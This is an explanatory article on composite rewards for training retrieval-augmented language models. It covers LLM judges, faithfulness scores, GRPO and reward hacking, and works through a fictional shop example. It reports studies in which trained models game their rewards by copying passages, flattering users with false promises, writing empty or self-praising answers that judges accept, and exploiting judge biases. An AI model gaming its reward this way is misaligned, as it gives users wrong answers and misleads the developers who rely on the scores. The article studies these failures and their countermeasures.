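# Composite Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models: LLM Judges, Faithfulness, Retrieval Recall, User Feedback, and the Risks of Weighting Them

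## What a composite reward is and how a model learns from it

A composite reward is a single number that combines several scores of the same piece of work, usually as a weighted sum. Developers of language models use composite rewards in reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Composite rewards suit assistants that answer questions from a collection of documents. A good answer must be correct, and it should also be supported by the documents, satisfy the user and arrive quickly. No single score measures all of these qualities.

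Such assistants work by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component, the retriever, compares the user's question with the document collection and fetches the passages that look most relevant. The language model then receives the question and the passages and writes an answer. In some systems, the retriever stays fixed and developers train the model only to write answers. In others, the model also learns what to search for and how often.

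The model under training is the policy. Given a question and some passages, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and therefore to every possible answer. A rollout is one sampled attempt, including any searches the model makes and its final answer. The reward is a number that scores the attempt, and for language models it is usually given once, at the end, for the whole answer. Because the policy samples its tokens, it writes different answers to the same question on different attempts. Training depends on this variation because it works by comparing attempts.

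### From dashboards to training

Many of the scores now used in these rewards began as evaluation tools. *Ragas* (2023) proposed three measures for RAG systems, including faithfulness, meaning whether the claims in an answer follow from the retrieved passages. It computed them automatically by prompting a language model. Cloud companies later sold similar evaluations as a service. In March 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports RAG Evaluation (generally available)* announced a product that uses a language model to judge the correctness, completeness and faithfulness of a customer's system.

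By December the same platform also let customers train models on such judgments, which in spring had gone into reports for engineers to read. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025), customers could define reward functions with AI judges and built-in templates. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* lists "RAG faithfulness" among its judge templates.

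Researchers moved to composite rewards because the simplest reward for a question-answering model only checks its answer against a known correct one, and a model can pass that check while reasoning badly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined search models trained with rewards for only the final answer, and found that good task performance did not guarantee reasoning faithful to what the models had retrieved. The obvious response is to add faithfulness to the reward. Many practical questions also have no short reference answer, so developers have to use judges and other indirect measures.

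Moving these scores from evaluation to training matters because all of them are sometimes wrong. An error in a faithfulness score on a dashboard can mislead the engineer reading it, but it doesn't change the model. When the score is used as a reward, training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score well by mistake. A flaw that affected one answer in a hundred during evaluation can therefore come to affect most of them.

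### The weighted sum

With component scores r₁ to rₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, the usual composite reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

A penalty, such as one for slowness, has a negative weight. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent RAG*, give this formula as the typical one for training with several rewards. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) also describes the total reward for a RAG model as generally a weighted linear combination, and combines correctness and citation scores. The components vary by system. *MARAG-R1* (2025), whose model chooses among several search tools, combines a score for the overlap between its answer and the reference answer with one for finding the right documents and another for exploring the tools. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, observe that developers balancing conflicting aims typically resort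 to fixed weighted sums, although reinforcement learning offers more principled methods.

Commercial training platforms document the same method. Fireworks AI's *Advanced Reward Functions* includes code that gives weights of 0.3 each to helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and 0.1 to conciseness. Its accuracy function subtracts points for phrases such as "might be" and adds them for phrases such as "research shows", so a confident but false answer with enough of the rewarded phrases would get the maximum score. Fireworks AI presents the function as a simplified demonstration; a real system would use a fact-checking model or a database. Still, the example shows that a component may not measure what its name suggests. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a more flexible system, in which developers write their own formula to combine several scores. OpenAI is phasing out this system along with the fine-tuning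 service it belongs to. *Graders* also warns that models in training sometimes learn to exploit weaknesses in the grader, and recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts.

### Three answers to one question

Take a fictional electronics shop that trains a customer-support assistant. Every number in the example is an invention. The shop rewards each answer by the formula

R = 0.35 judge + 0.25 faithfulness + 0.15 context recall + 0.15 predicted thumbs-up − 0.10 latency

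All five scores run from 0 to 1. An LLM judge, a language model given grading instructions, rates the answer's overall quality. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Context recall is the share of the needed information that those passages contain. Another model predicts how likely the user is to click thumbs-up. Latency is the response time, scaled so that 1 is slowest.

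A customer bought headphones 21 days ago, opened the box, and asks whether he can get a refund. The retrieved passages contain the shop's rule: within 30 days, unopened goods qualify for a refund and opened goods for store credit. The policy model produces three answers.

Answer A is correct and in the model's own words. It explains that opened headphones do not qualify for a refund, that the customer can have store credit instead, that the limit is 30 days, and that he has nine days left. The faithfulness checker finds support for the first three claims but not the fourth, which requires subtraction. Answer B copies a passage about how long refunds take to reach a bank account. Every sentence in it has support, but it doesn't answer the question. Answer C assures the customer that he is within the 30 days and will get his money back. He hopes to hear this, but the claim about getting his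 money back is false.

| Component | Weight | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (copied) | Answer C (pleasing, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Context recall | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Latency | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| **Reward R** | | **0.6175** | **0.6500** | **0.6450** |

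For Answer A the sum is 0.28 + 0.1875 + 0.135 + 0.075 − 0.06 = 0.6175. Both bad answers score about 0.03 higher.

B and C beat A in different ways. The judge rates A well above B, which gives A a lead of 0.07 after weighting. B's perfect faithfulness offsets 0.0625 of that, and its faster response adds another 0.04. The judge gives A no lead over C. A's better faithfulness is worth 0.0625 and C's predicted thumbs-up is worth 0.06, so they nearly cancel, and C's shorter response time decides the comparison. The latency penalty therefore determines both results, even though it has the smallest weight. If the shop dropped it, A would come first with 0.6775, ahead of C with 0.675 and B with 0.67, but lowering A's judge score by just 0.01 would erase its 0.0025 lead over C.

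Real models also produce answers like Answer B. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that a faithfulness reward rises with every sentence a model copies from its passages, and that trained models exploit this. Every existing training method it compared raised the reward, but two LLM judges comparing whole answers did not prefer any of the resulting models to the model before training.

### How GRPO turns the reward into an update

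A reward of 0.65 has no effect until an algorithm converts it into a change in the model. One common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier algorithms of this family trained a second network to estimate how well the policy should be expected to do on each question. GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for the same question, scores each one, and takes the group's average as the standard of comparison. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

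advantage of rollout i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the rollout gets that same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Clipping limits these changes by removing the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a small factor in one round. An optional penalty, the KL divergence, limits them further by growing as the policy moves away from a reference model. DeepSeekMath used both. The open-source training library documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* manual sets the KL penalty to zero by default, and the manual cites studies that found the penalty unnecessary. The library also accepts several reward functions with a list of weights and sums the weighted rewards before it reports the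 overall reward.

For the three support answers the mean reward is 0.6375. The answers lie −0.0200, +0.0125 and +0.0075 away from it, and the standard deviation is about 0.0143. Division gives the advantages:

| | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6175 | −0.0200 | −1.40 |
| Answer B | 0.6500 | +0.0125 | +0.87 |
| Answer C | 0.6450 | +0.0075 | +0.52 |

These figures use the standard deviation as defined in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared distances from the mean by the number of rollouts. Dividing by that number minus one, as statisticians do for samples, gives −1.14, +0.71 and +0.43, with the same signs and order.

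These numbers are surprisingly large. If a grader instead gave 1 to the only correct answer of three and 0 to the other two, the correct answer's advantage would be +1.41. GRPO therefore pushes against Answer A, which lost by 0.03, about as hard as it would push in favour of a correct answer that won outright. If the shop multiplied all its weights by ten, the gaps and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold, and the advantages would not change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related effect in which the standard deviation is small, and the advantages are larger, on questions where nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong.

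Developers can switch the division off, so that each advantage is just the answer's reward minus the mean. The push against Answer A is then much weaker relative to the pushes in groups with wider reward gaps. Training still pushes against Answer A, though, because the reward itself ranks the answers in the wrong order.

The update also treats all parts of an answer the same way. It makes the tokens in which Answer A correctly offers store credit less likely, along with the rest of that answer, and it makes the tokens in which Answer C promises a refund more likely.

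A good answer's advantage also depends on the other answers in its group. If a fourth rollout of garbled text received a reward of 0.10, the mean would fall to about 0.50. Answer A's advantage would then be +0.49, while B and C would receive +0.63 and +0.61. Training would reinforce all three, but B and C slightly more than the better answer, A. Real groups are larger (DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question), and early in training they contain many poor rollouts. A flawed composite can therefore improve a model for some time, because it separates competent answers from garbage. The harm comes later, when most rollouts are competent and the remaining differences in reward are misleading.

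### Reward hacking

The shop's true objective is to have customers' questions answered correctly and usefully. No component measures that exactly, and the composite is a proxy for it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

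J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A reward is hackable if it and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose policy π answers the headphone question as in Answer A and policy π′ answers it as in Answer B. The composite ranks π′ higher, 0.65 against 0.6175, but the true objective ranks π higher, so the shop's reward is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot whose reward is also a weighted sum. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot's designers give each room a reward of 1. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom therefore earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), even though it is truly worth less (2.5 against 3). The reversal comes only from the weights, since every room that deserves a reward gets one. If the kitchen were worth 2, equal weights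 would be harmless.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, such reversals are possible for any two reward functions unless both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. Every other pair is therefore hackable. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such functions increase in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and adjusting the policy's probabilities can produce that change.

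Practically every composite reward fails this standard, so the standard is of limited use for judging any particular one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, because training may never reach the policies on which the two rankings disagree. They cite Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The practical risk of a composite therefore depends on how easily training finds policies on which the rankings disagree. In the support example it finds them easily, because copying a passage takes less skill than working out how many days are left.

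*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for rewards with several components, based on the policies that training moves towards. A composite exhibits multi-reward hacking if every policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than some policy with a lower composite reward. If the three support answers are the only options, the shop's formula also meets this definition, because Answer B gets the highest composite reward but Answer A is better.

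### Composites without reinforcement learning

Developers also use these sums without updating the model's parameters. In best-of-n selection, the system samples n answers to a question and shows the user the one with the highest composite score, so the customer with the headphones would receive the passage about bank transfers. In prompt optimisation, a program tries many versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the one whose answers score best on average. An instruction to quote the passages word for word could be selected for the same reason Answer B is.

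The danger remains even when the parameters are left unchanged. Yang and colleagues describe a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that, when a system optimises a proxy while answering, true performance tends to rise at first and then decline as the optimisation grows stronger. For best-of-n, stronger optimisation means a larger n, and three hundred samples are much more likely than three to include an answer that exploits the formula.

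## The LLM judge

The judge has the largest weight in the shop's formula, 0.35, yet it gave the correct Answer A and the false Answer C the same score, 0.80. Developers accept such mistakes because a rule-based check needs something definite to check an answer against, such as a known number or a set of software tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, name this dependence on ground-truth answers as the main limit of rule-based rewards. No rule can establish whether an explanation is clear, whether it omits something the customer needs, or whether the assistant should have admitted that the documents don't cover the question.

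People can assess these things, but not fast enough for training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes runs of 300 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question, which makes 153,600 answers to grade in one run. Training with a judge's scores can also bring real improvement. In the same experiments, training a small model on writing tasks with a judge's scores raised its result on a writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6, and two other judges almost always preferred its texts to those of the untrained model.

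### What happens in a judge call

For each answer, the training program assembles a prompt for the judge with grading instructions, the user's question and the answer. In a RAG system, the prompt should also contain the retrieved passages, because otherwise the judge can compare the answer only with what it learned in training. Some prompts also include a reference answer.

The instructions also specify the format of the verdict. Suppose the shop asks for a short explanation followed by a whole number from 0 to 10. For Answer C, the judge writes that the reply is friendly and direct and accounts for the 30-day limit, then gives it an 8. A script extracts the 8, divides it by ten and passes 0.80 to the composite. The explanation has no effect on the reward, even if it contains an obvious mistake.

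Other prompts require a shorter reply from the judge, or a much longer one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that see a question, a reference answer and the model's answer and reply only YES or NO, which the program turns into 1 or 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) prints in full a prompt that gives the judge a list of criteria. The judge returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each one, and a program adds up the weights.

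Some judges write no text at all. A reward model is a language model whose developers have replaced its text output with a single number. It often learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and its training minimises

loss = −log σ(R(better answer) − R(worse answer))

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no fixed range. In a test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, two reward models from the same series separated better from worse answers by 4.36 and 9.15 points on average. Developers who want to add such a score to a faithfulness score between 0 and 1 have to rescale it first.

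A newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each permitted verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that a typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per judgment as a typed decision model. The probabilities give a finer reward than a verdict alone, but they also carry biases that the verdict would hide. Adding an irrelevant cue, such as a fake citation or an emotional tone, often moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict.

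### One answer, two answers or a checklist

Scoring each answer separately takes one call per rollout and puts all answers on the same scale. But the scale is coarse, and GRPO magnifies differences between scores. Suppose the judge's score, divided by 10, is the whole reward, and eight equally good answers to the headphone question get seven 8s and, by chance, one 7. The mean is 0.7875 and the standard deviation about 0.033, so the answer scored 7 gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. A score of 0 instead of 7 would also have produced −2.65, so a random one-point error is penalized as heavily as a complete failure. Averaging several scores per answer would reduce such errors but take several times as many calls.

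A judge that compares two answers does not need a stable scale, but developers must convert its comparisons into a reward. They can compare every answer in the group with every other and use each answer's share of wins. For eight answers this takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The average share of wins is always one half, so this reward can identify the best answer in the group but cannot show that all eight are wrong. The verdicts can also change when the same prompt is repeated. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice to five language models from 2026, which repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on a varied set of user questions.

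A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, usually written for the particular question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the usual reward is

R = (weights of the criteria met) / (weights of all criteria)

Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns credit for avoiding them. One wrong verdict among thirty equally weighted criteria shifts the score by about 0.03, so random errors do less damage than in a single overall grade, although errors in the same direction still add up. Developers can also see which criteria earned the points, which they can't learn from an overall grade of 8 out of 10.

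However, a rubric cannot rank answers that all receive full credit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that at one stage of training, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups. Any difference in reward within those groups had to come from other terms, such as length penalties. In the shop's composite, the latency penalty could determine which of several such answers gets the highest reward.

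Adding up criteria also lets an answer make up for missing an essential one by meeting easy ones. Suppose the headphone question has six equally weighted criteria, again invented: the answer should state that opened headphones don't qualify for a refund, offer store credit, mention the 30-day limit, explain how to send the item back, give contact details, and thank the customer. Answer A meets the first three and scores 0.50. A longer version of Answer C, which still promises the refund but adds return instructions, contact details, and thanks, meets the last four and scores 0.67.

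### Measured biases

An LLM judge is biased when it reacts systematically to something that should not affect its verdict. Plain mistakes, such as missing a wrong calculation, are a separate problem. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, which helped to popularise LLM judges. They also described three biases: towards answers in a particular position, towards longer answers and towards the judge's own answers. These biases have since changed a good deal, and they vary widely between judges.

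Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges on pairs of answers where people had preferred one answer to the other. They rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained a superficial feature and the better one lost it, then measured the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. To test the effect of position, they instead moved the better answer from first place to second. The table gives the percentages for six judges.

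| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Agreeing with or flattering the user | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 52.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 45.8 |
| Prometheus 7B v2 (trained as a judge) | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 30.8 |
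| Skywork Reward V2 8B (reward model) | 12.5 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 10.5 | not applicable |

Training an existing model to judge evidently doesn't guarantee a better judge, since Prometheus did worse than the general-purpose Qwen3-8B on everything except position. High accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee that a judge is hard to mislead, either. Zhou and colleagues found two reward models with the same accuracy, about 83%, but one was twice as easy to mislead as the other. The choice of judge matters all the more because training needs so many calls that developers often pick a cheap one.

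Position bias has nearly disappeared from recent large models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and measured a preference for the first or second position of at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same position. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped, then subtracted how often they changed when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was at most 6% for the 2026 models, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o. Developers who must use a more susceptible judge can run each comparison in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. This bias doesn't arise when the judge scores each answer separately.

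Length is harder to deal with because judges now differ in whether they favor longer answers. Soumik tested judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The preference for the longer answer was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to zero for GPT-4o, and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, and all of them penalized padding so strongly that they often rejected the better answer when it was the padded one, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Replacing an old judge with a new one may therefore change whether training makes answers longer or shorter.

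Formatting produced the largest effects in Soumik's comparison. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings, bullet points and similar markup to plain prose with the same content, by 0.40 to 0.76; GPT-4o's preference was 0.10. Easier reading probably doesn't explain all of this preference. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 models were no less sensitive than their predecessors to an emotional tone or a fake citation. Part of this reaction may be justified, because the emotional rewriting could also have made answers less clear, and a judge has some reason to distrust an invented source.

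The preference for agreement helps Answer C. Answers of this kind misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 8% of the cases it had previously judged correctly, and Qwen3-8B in 27%.

Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs, is the least settled of these biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text tend to score their own answers higher. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a strong model may also rank its own answers first because they are better. Soumik's judges did not consistently favour their own model families. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a figure of 10% to 25% for preference within a model family, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a table that mixes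 reported and expected values.

In GRPO, this bias would do no harm if it were uniform. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the policy's model family raises each reward and the group's mean by the same amount, and it cancels when the mean is subtracted to compute the advantages. The bonus affects training only if some answers in the group resemble the judge's own style more than others, in which case the policy learns that style.

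### Answers without content

Some judges also accept answers with no substance. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and produced only generic solution openings of fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these correct, even though it was given the reference answer each time.

The researchers then tried ten such responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. On a benchmark of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 less than 1%. Rates differed between benchmarks, and GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone in up to 35% of cases. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help.

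Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault by adding training data. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually just announces what is to come, and labelled it as a wrong answer. They then trained new judges on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. The smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted the ten test responses 0% of the time on the mixed-subject benchmark and at most about 3% of the time on a harder one. It still agreed closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The added examples cover empty openings, but a policy that learns to end with an empty assurance would exploit a different weakness. *OPD Before RL* found evidence of this in its training data, where 3,082 answers showed signs of claiming their own correctness and received an average rubric score of 0.83.

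### Training against a judge

To watch a policy learn to exploit a judge's bias, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the bias themselves. Their reward was

R = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and 0 if it doesn't. This is a composite reward with one useful component and one worthless one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with four such features on two datasets. In six of the eight runs the total reward went on rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never discovered the feature.

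The exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already occurred mostly in good answers, probably because training then reinforced both together. The damage was also visible on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

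Nobody labels the biases of a real judge in this way, so other researchers compare the training judge with a stronger one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

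The stronger judge also has biases. A constant bias would move its whole curve up or down, but could not make the curve fall while the other one rises. A bias that grows as the policy changes could, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like late in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the newly earned credit was undeserved. They asked three frontier models whether answers from their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, met the criteria that the training judge had newly credited them with meeting. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the new credit early in medical training and 65% at the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted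 related points in place of the required ones.

A better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric, though. When the three frontier models graded with the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical questions, but when they compared the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what rubrics contain. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it can go wrong, and about 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to criteria that forbid something or check whether claims are true.

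*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds the same reversal and attributes much of it to the addition of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored the result on two sets of HealthBench criteria. On detailed criteria of the kind used in training, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One example of these is whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

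The reward already favored naming more items before training began. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming an additional item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not change the physicians' score, so length alone was not the cause.

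When the researchers grouped the same criteria, word for word, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, above 26.0 but below the untrained model's 54.1. The headphone rubric shows why grouping doesn't remove the problem. If the refund rule, store credit and the 30-day limit form one group and the three courtesies another, the long version of Answer C drops from 0.67 to 0.50, which only ties it with Answer A.

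The medical results from these last three studies are not fully independent, because all three took training rubrics from the RubricHub collection, tested on HealthBench, and used language models rather than doctors for the final scores. These graders may make the same mistakes as the training judge. Results in other fields are mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, but in science one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. However, the planted-bias experiments don't depend on RubricHub, and they support the same conclusion as the medical results.

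Yang and colleagues propose a countermeasure that takes little compute. At each training step, the program ignores a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria, the same ones for all answers in a group, so that the policy cannot rely on a trick that satisfies one particular criterion. Late in training, this raised the average score given by the stronger judge from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 on science questions, and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions. The science score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak, so the method slows the decline but does not stop it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

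### Judges trained for retrieved documents

In RAG, general judges seldom prefer an answer that says the documents don't contain the information. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models to correct this. They took an existing set of questions with retrieved passages, had several models answer the questions, and had another model label the answers. If the passages contained the answer, the preferred response addressed the question and kept to the passages, and the rejected one failed to do one or the other. If a necessary passage was missing, the preferred response declined to answer and the rejected one answered anyway.

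Just 4,000 such pairs made a large difference. On ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 pairs of responses based on given documents, the best RAGferee model chose correctly 75.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model in the comparison. For questions that the documents could not answer, the figures were 81.6% and 23.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the general model favored unsupported answers. If a customer asked about a product missing from the shop's documents, such a judge would usually reward the assistant for making up an answer.

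The RAGferee model was also much better at recognising the more concise answer to a question (76.5% against 43.5%). This category includes penalising copied text like Answer B. The model was slightly worse at recognising the more complete summary. When Coman and colleagues trained the same models without showing them the passages, accuracy dropped to between 52% and 57%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Zeval*, trained a small judge for a narrower task, scoring how well a text supports an answer. In one call, the judge splits the answer into claims, quotes evidence for each and computes the share that is supported. To train it without human labels, the researchers generated answers while varying how strongly the source passage influenced each word. They therefore knew the correct order of the answers but not their correct scores, and used GRPO to reward the judge when its scores reproduced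 that order.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge was tested on a benchmark in which two people had picked the more faithful of two answers. It agreed with them 99.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The Ragas method with GPT-4o scored 94.0%, and the same small model before training scored 93.0%. But the benchmark is easy. It covers only 50 Wikipedia pages, and one answer in each pair came from a model that was not given the page. Even ROUGE-L, a formula that only measures shared wording, scored 90.0%.

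Both benchmarks consist of answers that predate the judges, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy on fixed comparisons may not predict how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning.

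## The faithfulness score

Faithfulness has a weight of 0.25 in the shop's formula, and it lowers the correct Answer A's total by 0.0625, enough to drop it from first place to last. Developers like the faithfulness score because a program can compute it for any customer's question from the answer and the retrieved passages, without a reference answer. For the same reason, the score can only show whether the answer agrees with the passages.

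### How the score is computed

The standard procedure comes from *Ragas*, in which Es and colleagues prompt a language model twice for each answer. The first prompt contains the question and the answer and asks for one or more statements from each sentence, so that long sentences become short assertions. The second contains the passages and the list of statements. For each statement the model gives a brief explanation and then a verdict: Yes if the passages support it, No if they don't. A program then computes

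faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

Ragas' current documentation, *Faithfulness*, gives the same formula with an example about Einstein. The retrieved text describes him as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. An answer that he was born in Germany on 20 March contains one supported and one unsupported statement, so it scores 1/2 = 0.5. The formula penalizes a contradicted date and a detail the text doesn't mention equally.

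Answer A, about the opened headphones, yields four statements:

| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Opened headphones do not qualify for a refund. | Yes |
| The customer can have store credit instead. | Yes |
| The limit is 30 days. | Yes |
| The customer has nine days left. | No |

The score is 3/4 = 0.75. The last verdict could be No even if the checker subtracted correctly. The passages contain the 30 days, but the 21 days since the purchase appear only in the customer's message, and the second Ragas prompt doesn't include the question.

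Because the score is a fraction, a model can raise it without supporting its claims any better. If Answer A drops the sentence about the nine days, its faithfulness becomes 3/3 = 1.00. With the other scores unchanged, its composite reward rises from 0.6175 to 0.68, which puts it above both bad answers even though it is now less useful. If it keeps the sentence and adds four copied from the shop's rules, faithfulness rises to 7/8 = 0.875. The score also depends on the model that splits the answer into statements. If that model merged the first two statements of the original answer, the score would be 2/3.

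### What the score ignores

A faithful answer can be false. If the shop's documents still contain last year's return period, an answer that repeats it scores 1.00, and an answer with the right period loses points. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* counts claims from the model's own knowledge as unfaithful even when they are correct. The score also doesn't measure completeness, so a single supported sentence scores as high as a full explanation.

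The faithfulness score also doesn't measure relevance, so Answer B gets full marks for its passage about bank transfers. Es and colleagues proposed a separate measure of relevance. A language model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and a program averages their similarity to the user's question. Questions written from Answer B would be about bank transfers, so it should score lower than Answer A. But this measure doesn't account for whether the answer is true, so Answer C could score well despite its false promise of a refund.

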